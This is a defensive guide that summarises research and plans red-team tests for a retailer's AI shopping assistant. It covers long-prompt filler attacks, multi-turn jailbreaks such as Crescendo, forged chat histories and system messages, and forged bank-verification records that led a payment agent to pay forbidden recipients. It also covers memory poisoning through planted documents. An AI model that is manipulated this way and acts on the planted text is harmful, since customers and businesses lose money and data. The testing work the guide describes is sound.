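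In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the subject of the filler mattered. They combined 80 harmful requests with long, harmless passages on related subjects. The attack success rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 23.7% to 42.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. On Gemini 2.0 Flash it rose only from 23% to 29%, a difference that could be due to chance with only 80 requests. Unrelated web code had much less effect on Llama than related text did. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' success with meaningless text on models from the same family, though the malicious instruction in their prompts may explain the difference. Testers can't yet assume that one kind of filler weakens refusals the most.

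The request's position also mattered. In prompts of 20,000 tokens, the attack was less successful when the request came at the end than at the beginning. Shah and colleagues suggest that in safety training a refusal usually follows a request immediately, so a long passage between the two is unfamiliar to the model. They advise developers to place the user's request last. The retailer's application can do this by putting policies and order records before the customer's message, but it can't control the order of text within a long message from the customer.

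### Safety or lost ability

A model can fail to cause harm because it refuses or because it can no longer do the task. Shah and colleagues recorded both how often models did not refuse and how often they completed the harmful task. Longer prompts made Mistral-7B refuse less often, but completed attacks still fell from 58% to 54.5% because its answers had become less capable. The lower attack rate therefore does not indicate that the model became safer.

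Hadeliya and colleagues examined this problem in agents, which can do harm by using tools. They used tasks from AgentHarm, a test set that pairs harmful and harmless jobs and supplies simulated tools. They chose the easiest versions, with detailed instructions, so that any decline would come from length rather than task difficulty. They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding, using random tokens, fiction, text related to the subject or descriptions of other tasks.

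With random padding placed after the task, the four models behaved differently:

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Harmless score fell from 80% to 40%; harmful score fell to about a third |
| Grok 4 Fast | Started at about 80% and fell substantially by 200,000 tokens | Harmless score fell to zero |
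| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's maximum length | Harmless score fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Harmful score started low and fell slightly |

The paper gives inconsistent refusal rates for Grok 4 Fast. The abstract puts the rate at about 10% with 200,000 tokens, but the results section describes it as half its original level, which would be about 40%. Although refusals fell in both accounts, the model did not complete more harmful tasks, because by then it could not complete harmless ones either. A later version that handled long prompts better without refusing more often could be much more dangerous.

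GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original level, and lost ability seems to account for more of this fall than extra refusals. The share of harmful tasks it did not refuse fell from about 95% to 60%, or 0.63 of the original level, while its score on harmless tasks fell to 0.5 of the original. Multiplying these gives 0.32, close to the observed third. This is a rough estimate because the scoring gave partial credit and the model may also have refused some harmless tasks.

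Even the extra refusals may not reflect better safety. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. When they extended the padding to 800,000 tokens, refusals fell again while the model's ability continued to decline.

Some agents refused only after calling one or more tools, and the share of these late refusals grew as prompts got longer, especially in Grok 4 Fast. This is another reason to score the whole conversation rather than just the final message.

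### Results on newer models

More recent models hold up better when a harmful request is stated outright. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 100 harmful requests. Each request was tested alone and within text from books, at total lengths of 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. On average, 100% of responses were safe without the added text, 96% at 16,000 tokens and 95% at 64,000.

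Gemini 3 Flash was the one large exception to the average, falling from 100% to 72% and then 55%, while Gemini 3 Pro, from the same provider, was still at 96%.

Fu and colleagues also split the same harmful requests into fragments that the model had to combine to work out the request. Splitting the requests made all 15 models less safe, even without the added text. The table averages the results for three ways of splitting them.

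| Share of safe responses to split requests | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 5% | 6% |
| Qwen3-next-80b-thinking | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| All 15 models | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Longer prompts usually made models less safe, but Qwen3-next became safer. Most of the decline in the average occurred by 16,000 tokens, only twice the length of the retailer's ordinary prompt.

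In control tests with harmless requests, GPT-oss-20b, a smaller model from OpenAI, correctly combined the fragments of at least 95% of requests at every length. It could therefore still do the task at 64,000 tokens, where only 40% to 53% of its responses to the harmful versions were safe. Its 99% safety score for requests stated outright at that length may be partly due to missing harmful requests rather than declining them, since its accuracy on the equivalent harmless requests had fallen to 75%. The scoring also counted partly harmful answers as safe, because a response was unsafe only if the judge gave it the maximum harm score of 5.

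The amount of reasoning strongly affected safety. Some models generate intermediate working before they answer, and the operator can choose how much. For split requests at 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b gave safe responses 12% of the time at low effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. Lowering the effort to save money can therefore make a model less safe, so a business needs to test the setting it will use.

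Extra refusal training can also make a model refuse more harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues tested two versions of a small reasoning model that other researchers had trained to be safer. The better one responded safely to an average of 82% of split requests, up from 34%, but it also refused 41.2% of harmless prompts, up from 1.6%. Ackerman and Panickssery avoided this side effect with a different model and a different attack, so it isn't inevitable.

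For the newest models, the published evidence comes mainly from the providers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories", meaning longer sequences of messages and actions, but it gives no figures by length. Elsewhere, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a substantial improvement, but an overall rate can't show whether refusals weaken at 100,000 tokens, and cybersecurity tests provide little evidence about how a model handles refund requests.

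### Running a length sweep

The retailer can test how prompt length affects its own assistant by repeating the same requests in prompts of several lengths. It might write 100 forbidden requests, such as refunds outside the policy or questions about another customer's order. For each, it would write a harmless counterpart that needs the same steps, such as a refund within the policy or a question about the customer's own order. The harmless requests show whether the assistant can still do the work as prompts get longer.

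The first run uses the ordinary prompt of about 8,000 tokens. Later runs add filler to reach 32,000, 128,000 and 512,000 tokens, and then the longest request the application can send, say 900,000. Testing five lengths gives a reasonable chance of detecting a refusal rate that changes unevenly as prompts grow. The filler should include material the assistant will read in use, such as old correspondence and policy documents, as well as unrelated prose and meaningless text. A fourth kind could be past conversations in which the assistant wrongly granted refunds, which adapts many-shot jailbreaking to the retailer's own risk. Testers should try each request in two positions, before the filler and after it.

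Testing every combination of 200 requests, four kinds of filler, two positions and five lengths would cost about $48,000 for input alone at GPT-6 Astra's uncached rates. Tool calls would add to this, because the application sends the text again after each one. For about $7,800, the retailer could instead test all five lengths with its own documents as filler and the request last, and test the other seven combinations of filler and position only at 128,000 tokens. If the model performed much worse with one of those seven, the testers could run that combination at every length.

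Several precautions keep the comparison fair:

- Testers should keep the model version, system prompt, tools and reasoning effort the same throughout.
- They should check the token count that the API reports, in case the application has shortened the prompt before sending it.
- The judge should see the request, the answer and the tool calls but not the filler, because a long text could affect a model judge as well.
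- The main sweep should run with the retailer's own guardrails off, and a second one with them on, since guardrails can also weaken on long text.

For each run, the testers record whether the assistant refused, whether it called a tool first, and whether it completed the task. They can then compare the two sets of requests as the prompt grows:

| Forbidden tasks completed | Harmless tasks completed | Likely explanation |
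|---|---|---|
| More | About the same | Refusals are weakening |
| Fewer | About the same | Refusals are becoming more reliable |
| Fewer | Fewer | The assistant is losing ability, and its refusals may be better or worse |
| About the same | Fewer | Refusals are probably weakening, but lost ability hides it |

Weaker refusals can be easy to overlook when the completion rate for forbidden tasks stays the same. Suppose the assistant completes 10% of forbidden tasks at both 8,000 and 512,000 tokens, while its success on harmless tasks falls from 90% to 45%. The ratio of forbidden-task completion to harmless-task success then doubles, from 11% to 22%. The refusal records can confirm whether weaker refusals are the cause.

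Using the same requests at each length also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the assistant refuses 80 of the 100 forbidden requests in short prompts and 71 in long ones. If these were two separate sets of requests, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 points, so a fall of 9 could be chance. But a request-by-request comparison might show that 12 changed from refusal to compliance and 3 changed the other way. If length had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Someone who compares many lengths and fillers will still get a few such results by chance, so the retailer should repeat any surprising result with new requests.

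If refusals stay reliable up to 128,000 tokens and then weaken, the retailer can make its application reject or shorten longer prompts. For customers with very long histories, the application would then need a search or a summary to supply the relevant part, and the retailer would have to test those steps too.

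## Testing conversations: how attacks build up over several turns

The length sweep sends each forbidden request once. A customer who gets a refusal can reply to it, and the application then sends the model the full conversation so far. Some requests that fail as a single message succeed at the end of such a conversation, so the retailer needs to test whole conversations as well.

### Why a sequence can succeed where one message fails

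An attacker can spread a harmful goal over several messages so that each looks acceptable alone. *MultiBreak* (2026), which presents a collection of multi-turn test attacks, reports that prompts that look harmless in isolation can draw harmful answers within a dialogue. The advantage of multi-turn attacks over single-turn attacks with the same goals grew with the number of turns. A check that reads one message at a time can therefore miss the attack. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026), a detector that judged each turn separately caught 47.1% of multi-turn attacks, while the study's own detector, which reads the whole conversation, caught 92.1%.

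The model's earlier answers also help the attacker. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write the model's response at turn *t* as

*r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁)

where *q*ₜ is the attacker's latest message and *H*ₜ₋₁ is the history, which includes everything the model has already answered. A customer might get the assistant to agree that the shop sometimes makes exceptions, then cite that answer when asking for one. A refusal would now sit awkwardly with text already in the context window, which makes it less likely. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits a similar tendency with invented past answers, which the retailer's customers can't insert. In a multi-turn attack the model writes the answers itself, so an ordinary chat window is enough.

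An attacker can learn from a refusal what to change. Some automated attacks plan all their messages in advance, and others write each one after reading the last answer. Crescendo, which Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan introduced in 2024, is of the second kind. It opens with innocuous questions and moves gradually towards the forbidden one. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the part of Crescendo that writes the messages with the equivalent parts of other attacks, its success rate fell substantially. They suggest that Crescendo's original version did better because it responded to the model's answers, although the parts they swapped differed in other ways too.

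Crescendo also removes refused exchanges from the history before it tries again, so the refusal can't influence the next answer. The retailer's customers can't do this unless the chat window lets them edit earlier messages, but they can start a new conversation.

Training against single-turn attacks may not carry over to conversations. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested a small Llama model that other researchers had hardened by changing how it processes harmful requests internally. Unfamiliar single-turn attacks had succeeded against models hardened this way only 3.8% of the time on average, but 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks succeeded against this one. The 50-point gap is too large to dismiss, although the two figures come from different tests. The higher figure rests on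 ten harmful goals with 20 attempts each, and the model that scored the attempts did not always apply the paper's definition of success.

Measurements inside the models partly explain how these attacks work. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) looked for patterns that separate harmful conversations from harmless ones in the numbers that three small open models compute while processing them. They found that the separation became clearer in later turns and was generally weaker when they removed the history or merged the conversation into one message. But the pattern for harmfulness was only weakly related to the pattern that separated failed attacks from successful ones. The models' internal state apparently encoded that the conversation was harmful, but this did not reliably lead to a refusal.

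The evidence is correlational, and later turns may be easier to classify only because attackers state their goal more openly by then. But if the finding holds for larger models, a separate detector could use information that refusal training does not use.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 closed models

*Proprietary Problems*, published by Cisco in May 2026, is the largest comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks on commercial models. Cisco tested 15 models whose weights are not public, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It sent each model 2,006 single-turn prompts, or 30,090 in all, and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. The attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-turn attacks and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks.

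| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
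| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

The five Claude models had single-turn rates between 2.19% and 3.64%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest multi-turn rate among them, at 16.20%. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, with multi-turn rates of about 12%, resisted these attacks better than the full GPT-5.4.

A buyer who looked only at single-turn scores would rank the models wrongly. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 are almost level on single-turn attacks, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite looks weak on the single-turn test but had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all the models.

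Turning on reasoning halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast. This is consistent with Fu and colleagues' finding that more reasoning effort helps with long prompts.

Cisco sorted the multi-turn attacks into five strategies: role-play, ambiguity and misdirection, rewording after a refusal, splitting the request into parts, and gradual escalation. In this test, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy. Average success across all models ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play, but within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart.

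An earlier Cisco study, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), found a wider gap in eight models with published weights. It reported an average ASR of 13.11% for single-turn attacks and 64.21% for multi-turn attacks. Multi-turn rates ranged from 25.86% for Google's Gemma-3-1B-IT to 92.78% for Mistral Large-2. The study describes the increase as twofold to tenfold, but its figures show increases of about 1.7 to 8.5 times.

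Chang and colleagues attribute the smallest gap, Gemma's, to Google's emphasis on safety. The model's size may be another reason. Gemma-3-1B-IT has about a billion parameters, by far the fewest of the eight models, so some attacks may have failed because it could not produce a competent harmful answer.

### What the Cisco figures leave unsettled

Sending several messages also gives an attacker several chances. If ten attempts were independent and each had GPT-5.4's single-turn success rate of 2.74%, at least one would succeed 24% of the time, which is almost exactly the model's multi-turn rate. Real attempts aren't independent, so the match is a coincidence, but extra chances alone could produce a rise of this size. Cisco's comparison does not separate the effect of extra chances from the effect of a growing conversation.

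Extra chances can't explain why the Nova models' rates fell. The two test sets probably differ in the kinds of manipulation they contain as well as in the number of turns, and the Nova models may be weak against some kinds that appear only in the single-turn set.

A fairer comparison tests the same requests as single prompts and as multi-turn conversations. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) did this in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, using models that are now old, and found average success rates of 21.0% for single prompts and 24.1% for multi-turn conversations. The averages were close, but Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 showed opposite patterns. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% only as a single prompt. Of those on GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single prompt and none only over several turns. Testing only one of the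 two formats can therefore miss many successful attacks.

Cisco's margins of error are probably too narrow. The published intervals treat attacks as independent, but each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average, and attacks in the same conversation are likely to have the same result. If GPT-5.4 received an average share of the attacks, 466, its margin would be about four percentage points. With a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same conversation, the margin would be almost seven. Gemini 3 Pro would still be clearly worse than the Claude models, but chance could explain most of the ranking among the eight models with rates between 7.89% and 16.20%.

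The success rate per attack also doesn't determine how many conversations contained a successful attack. GPT-5.4's rate of 24.68% could mean that about a quarter of conversations did, if the successes were clustered together, or about three-quarters, if they were spread at random.

The rates also don't predict how a finished product would perform, because Cisco tested the models without a customer's system prompt or guardrails, and its researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts. They also reused the success labels from the original test runs without judging the answers again. Few of the subjects resemble the retailer's risks, but extracting hidden prompts does. It succeeded in 41.33% of 75 attacks across all the models, with a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points.

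Cisco, which sells a product called AI Defense, concludes in a blog post that protection has to move outside the model. Neither of its studies tested guardrails, so they give businesses a reason to try guardrails but no evidence that they work. Amy Chang, who worked on both studies, makes a more limited claim in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*: "Guardrails attenuate risk but do not eliminate it."

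### Cisco's three practices

Cisco proposes three practices for organisations that release or deploy models:

1. Publish ASR for each of the five multi-turn strategies with every model release.
2. Retest the three single-turn manipulations and the three content types with the highest ASR, and hold a release for review if any of them gets worse by more than 3 percentage points.
3. Send a model for manual review if its single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points in either direction.

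Reporting results separately for each attack strategy is easy to justify, because a low average success rate can hide one strategy that works well. A retailer that rents a model can ask the provider for these results, but will probably have to produce its own for the finished assistant.

The 3-point threshold is too low for a single manipulation or content type. Cisco chose it to exceed the largest margin of error on its full single-turn test, which was 2.11 points with 2,006 prompts. The difference between two releases has a larger margin, about 2.98 points, so the threshold is barely high enough even for the full set. Each type has fewer prompts. With 100 prompts and a success rate of 30%, the margin on the difference would be about 13 points, and many harmless updates would trigger a review. The retailer could use more prompts per type, or repeat the test before it holds a release.

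The 15-point rule checks the gap between a model's results on the two tests, not how dangerous the model is. It flags eight of the 15 models, including Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate. It doesn't flag Claude Opus 4.6, whose multi-turn rate was twice as high, and it would pass a model that failed 60% of the time on both tests. The retailer therefore also needs a limit on the failure rate in each test.

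### Recorded attacks on a payment agent

A later study, *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026), found almost no general advantage for multi-turn attacks. It used messages from a public contest with a $6,500 prize fund, in which people tried to make an AI agent at a simulated bank transfer money against its rules. The contest produced 4,371 usable attacks from 1,128 sessions. Uchibeke replayed them against 14 models from eight developers, once with only the attacker's final message and once with the full sequence. He ran each version with the model alone and with an external check on every transfer, and completed 225,964 trials.

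The contest had five levels with different payment rules. Levels 2 to 4 provide the useful comparison because they allowed payments to some recipients and forbade all others. A failure meant that money went to a forbidden recipient. This was determined from the record of executed transfers, so no judge had to interpret the conversation.

With the model alone, this happened in 140 of 76,842 trials:

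| Type of attack | Final message only | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Forged records and similar injected text | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
| False claims of authority | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| All other types | 4 of 18,255 | 5 of 17,669 |

Almost all of the multi-turn gain came from one technique. In 103 attempts from eight sessions, the attacker's text imitated a record showing that the bank had already verified the recipient. These attempts account for 111 of the 112 successes with full sequences in the table's first row. They worked more by giving the models false evidence that the payment satisfied a rule than by persuading them to ignore the rule.

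The forged record seems to have depended on the rest of the conversation to work. Only one of the 532 final-message trials for this group succeeded. Those trials covered 38 attempts on each of 14 models, presumably the attempts whose last message contained the forgery.

The technique worked on seven models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. It failed on the other seven, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

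The 140 successes also came from very few attackers. One of the 790 sessions produced 67 of them, and 24 sessions produced them all. The rise from 5 to 13 for false claims of authority could therefore reflect one or two people, and another contest might reveal a different technique or none.

A live attacker could probably do more than this design shows. Contest participants wrote each recorded message in response to the contest's agent, and the replay sent it unchanged even if the new model had answered differently. Cisco's attackers could adapt to each model. Cisco also counted harmful or forbidden answers, whereas Uchibeke counted only money that reached the wrong recipient. The two results are compatible. The retailer's refund tool is more like the payment agent than like a model answering questions about violence.

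### The external check

The check compared each proposed transfer with the written rules before any money moved, without reading the conversation. With the check in place, no money went to a forbidden recipient in 69,297 trials. In the 68,970 cases that Uchibeke could match by model, attack and replay method, there were 105 failures without the check and none with it. Because trials from one session are related, he puts the upper limit on failures at 0.38% of sessions (3 divided by 790).

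The check allowed 25,453 of the 25,640 transfers that models requested, so it did not achieve this by stopping all payments. Of the 187 transfers it blocked, 148 were to a forbidden recipient. The models requested transfers at almost the same rate in both conditions.

A zero was nearly guaranteed, however, because the study defined failure as a payment to a forbidden recipient, and the check blocks those payments. Only a software fault or a way around the check could have produced a failure. The useful finding is that manipulating the model gave attackers no influence over the check. Guardrails that evaluate text can't offer the same assurance, because the attacker writes some of that text.

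The check also stops only actions that break its rules. At one level, 809 of 1,293 prompts led all 14 models to pay the approved recipient. The rules permitted those payments, and Uchibeke did not determine whether the stated reasons were true. For the retailer, a rule that refunds may go only to the original payment card would stop theft by strangers but not a refund to a customer who isn't entitled to one. Preventing that refund would require a rule that checks the order date and the returns policy.

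All the messages came from attackers, so the study cannot measure how often the check wrongly blocks honest customers. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, and he designed, ran and analysed the test himself. He discloses this and has published the trial data, so others can recompute the main counts.

### Evidence on the newest models

APort Vault includes several models released after Cisco's report, but its attackers could not adapt to them. Other recent tests have a similar gap. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tests Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among others, but uses no adaptive attacks over several steps.

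*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) comes closer because it includes an automated attacker that revises its prompts after failures, though not within one growing conversation. The study ran two kinds of attack on all three models, using 7,826 harmful goals. These attacks succeeded for 2.72% of the goals against Claude Fable 5, 5.76% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Claude Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, so a newer version can be weaker than the one it replaces. Success rates again varied widely by subject, and 45.6% of the attempts to get advice on psychological manipulation succeeded against Fable 5.1.

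### How retries and judges change the result

Two testers can attack the same model with the same method and report very different success rates. Zhang and colleagues ran five published multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful goals, using a large and a small budget. The large budget followed each attack's original design and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model. The small budget allowed ten exchanges, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts. The researchers scored the results first with each attack's own judge and then counted only successes on which three judges agreed. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) against GPT-5.

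| Attack | Own judge, large budget | Own judge, small budget | Three judges, large budget | Three judges, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

When the budget and judge changed, Foot-in-the-Door fell from second place to last, mainly because of the judge, while Crescendo rose from last to second because neither change affected its success rate much. A vendor could truthfully report an attack success rate (ASR) of either 71% or 8% for Foot-in-the-Door against the same model, so an ASR is hard to interpret without knowing the budget and judge used.

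Requiring three judges to agree gives a stricter result but not necessarily a correct one, because one overly strict or careless judge can veto a real success. The payment records in APort Vault give a clearer measure of judge error. Uchibeke had two language models read the conversations and compared their verdicts with the confirmed failures. One model found 99.1% of the confirmed failures, and the other found only 64.4%.

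A low success rate may also mean only that the retailer's testers are using weak attacks. Zhang and colleagues combined parts of Crescendo and X-Teaming into an attack that beat both originals on 19 of 21 models.

### Running a multi-turn test

The retailer can start with 50 forbidden outcomes taken from its failure conditions, such as a refund after the deadline or a sentence from another customer's correspondence. Testers try to produce each one with seven strategies: Cisco's five, the unverified claims of permission that Talos found in attackers' logs, and forged records. An automated attacker can make most of the attempts, and a few experienced people can add their own.

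Before the test begins, the retailer sets limits of, say, ten customer messages per conversation and three conversations for each combination of outcome and strategy. Five messages could be too few, because *SafeDialBench* (2025) reports that models' safety scores stayed steady for three or four turns and then fell sharply. The plan produces 1,050 conversations. If the model's input averages 9,000 tokens per turn, the total input would cost about $950 at GPT-6 Astra's uncached rate, excluding tool calls and the attacker and judge models.

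The budget should stay the same when the retailer compares models or guardrails, but a new model sometimes needs a larger budget. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), GPT-6 repeatedly reached a limit of 12 tool calls, so the researchers raised it to 32 for the newer models. They kept the runs under the old limit to check whether the change had affected the comparison. The retailer can make the same check by running part of the test under both budgets.

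To find out whether conversation itself helps the attacker, testers also send 30 separate messages for each outcome, as many as in three full conversations. If gradual escalation reaches 12 of the 50 outcomes and separate messages reach 11, the attacker has gained mostly from having more chances, and limiting repeated requests may help. If separate messages reach only two, the growing conversation history is probably responsible for the escalation's success.

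For each strategy, the results should give the share of outcomes reached in the first conversation, the share reached within three conversations, and the message at which each success occurred. Fifty outcomes allow only a rough estimate. By the rule for tests without a success, a strategy that fails on all 50 could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%. The retailer should retest any strategy that works on new outcomes. It shouldn't treat the 1,050 conversations as independent trials, since they all pursue the same 50 outcomes.

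The payment ledger shows whether a refund went through, but human reviewers have to check the judge's verdicts on promises, leaks and harmful answers. For each strategy, they read in full every conversation the judge marked as a success and a random sample of those it marked as failures. If the judge marks 40 conversations as successes and reviewers find two missed successes in a sample of 100 from the other 1,010, it has probably missed about 20 in all. That is half as many as it found, so the retailer needs a larger sample or a better judge.

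When the testers repeat the procedure with the retailer's guardrails on, the attacker has to start over and adapt to the new replies. Replaying the first conversations would take less work, but it would test the guardrails only against an attacker who ignores every block.

The retailer may also be able to use the message numbers to set a simple limit. If most successful attacks come after the sixth message, it could pass longer conversations to staff, though this would add work and delay some honest customers. Attackers could get around the limit by opening a new conversation, so the application would have to count messages by account. If the assistant keeps memory between sessions, even a new conversation may carry over part of the old one.

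## Testing stored state: memory, retrieved documents and shortened histories

The conversation tests assumed that customers can write only their own messages. But someone may also have written or changed the earlier turns, stored memories, documents and tool results that the application adds. Testers therefore have to find out who can write to each source and how long a change lasts.

| What enters the context window | Who could have written or changed it | How long it lasts |
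|---|---|---|
| History sent by the customer's device | The customer, or other software on the device | The rest of the conversation |
| Long-term memory | The customer, or anyone whose text the assistant read before saving | Every later session, until the memory expires or someone deletes it |
| Retrieved documents and tool results | Staff, suppliers, reviewers, senders of email | As long as the passage stays in the source |
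| Shortened history | The summarising model, or the rule that cuts old messages | The rest of the conversation, with further losses at each new summary |

### Histories sent by the customer's device

Some chat applications store the conversation in the customer's browser, which sends the whole history back with every new message. The business then doesn't need to run a database of conversations, but a customer can edit the request to change the assistant's earlier replies or add turns that never happened.

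*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 plugins, which are ready-made add-ons that put a chatbot on a website. More than 10,000 sites used them. Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 sites, accepted the conversation history sent by the browser without checking it. Seven of those eight also accepted forged system messages. Providers train models to follow system messages over user messages.

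The researchers then ran each attack ten times on 11 models to measure how much forging helps an attacker. The table gives the average number of successes in ten when the system prompt told the chatbot to refuse tasks outside its role.

| Attacker's goal | Ordinary user message | Forged assistant message | Forged system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | 0 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Write computer code | 0 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
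| Misuse a notification tool | 3.8 | 6.7 | 4.0 |

The last column covers only the five OpenAI models, because the others don't accept extra system messages. On those five, ordinary messages never led to tool misuse, so forging helped there too. The models are now old, and the researchers picked the most effective of five wordings for each goal, so the differences between columns are more useful than the rates. Training and the system prompt together stopped ordinary messages from achieving two of the three goals, but stopped far fewer forged messages.

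Live sites had the same weakness. On 300 sites that used the most popular plugin, a plain request revealed the system prompt in 1% of cases, while a forged history revealed it in about 55%. The plugin's developer fixed the flaw after Kaya and colleagues reported it. The second most popular plugin remained vulnerable and now only logs a warning.

The remedy is to keep the history on the server. The browser sends only the new message and a conversation number, and the server checks that the conversation belongs to the logged-in customer. If the device has to hold the history, the server can sign it with a secret key and reject any version that doesn't match the signature. The signature should also cover the conversation number and the latest turn, or the server might accept an old history from before a refusal.

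Attackers can still alter a history stored on the server. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) lists compromised databases and memory shared between agents as ways to do this, so the retailer also has to limit which programs can write to the store. Customers can still type text that imitates an official record, as contestants did in APort Vault.

A tester can check for this weakness by changing one harmless word in an earlier answer, such as the colour of a kettle, before the browser resends it, and then asking the assistant what colour it mentioned. If the assistant gives the altered colour, the application is accepting the history sent by the device without checking it. One such result is enough to confirm the weakness, because it is a fault in the software rather than a tendency of the model. A business that buys its chatbot from a third party, as one of Kroll's retail clients is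 doing, can run the same test before launch.

### Long-term memory

Suppose the retailer also wants the assistant to remember customers' preferences. A memory system saves facts from one session and adds the relevant ones to later sessions. Either the model or a separate program that reads the conversation chooses what to save, and both may save something from a supplier's page as if the customer had said it. For example, a page could leave behind a false preference for the supplier's own brand, which would bias later recommendations.

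*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of attack with an attacker who controlled only a document. The researchers measured whether the assistant saved a false memory from the document, whether a later session retrieved it, and whether it changed what the assistant did. They tested the first step with 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of the false memories and Kimi-K2.6 saved 95%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 meant to influence its use of tools.

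To test the later steps of the attack, the researchers used 400 of the false memories in new conversations without the original document. According to the paper's abstract, the memories, once retrieved, led to the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of the tests that involved tools. The introduction gives the same range for how often models retrieved the memories, so the figure should be treated with some caution. When all three steps were combined and a separate program managed memory, the attack succeeded in 41.0–73.9% of the tests of conversational behaviour.

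The researchers achieved these rates with planted text they had improved by automated search, so a casual attacker would probably succeed less often. Some defences reduced the number of false memories saved, but not reliably across models. Pulipaka and colleagues also cite industry reports, including one by Microsoft's Defender team, that such attacks work in realistic settings.

The design of the memory system affects the risk. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, and finds Hermes substantially more vulnerable. Hermes saves to memory more freely, and it copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, which gives an outsider's text the same position as the operator's instructions. The paper concludes that agents become easier to poison in proportion to how freely they use memory. A comparison of two agents can suggest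 that freer use increases the risk, but it can't establish that the increase is proportional.

The memories an assistant already holds also affect whether an attack succeeds. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), which used older models, correct and relevant memories reduced the attack's success on a Llama model to zero. Retrieving ten memories instead of three made attacks more successful. The retailer should therefore test both new accounts with empty memories and accounts with long records.

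Memories can also lose the record of where they came from. Many systems periodically merge entries, so "the supplier says this kettle has a lifetime guarantee" may become "this kettle has a lifetime guarantee". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of 49 combinations of memory system and model. In 48 of them, merging dropped the limits on how a memory could be used. Labelling each stored memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

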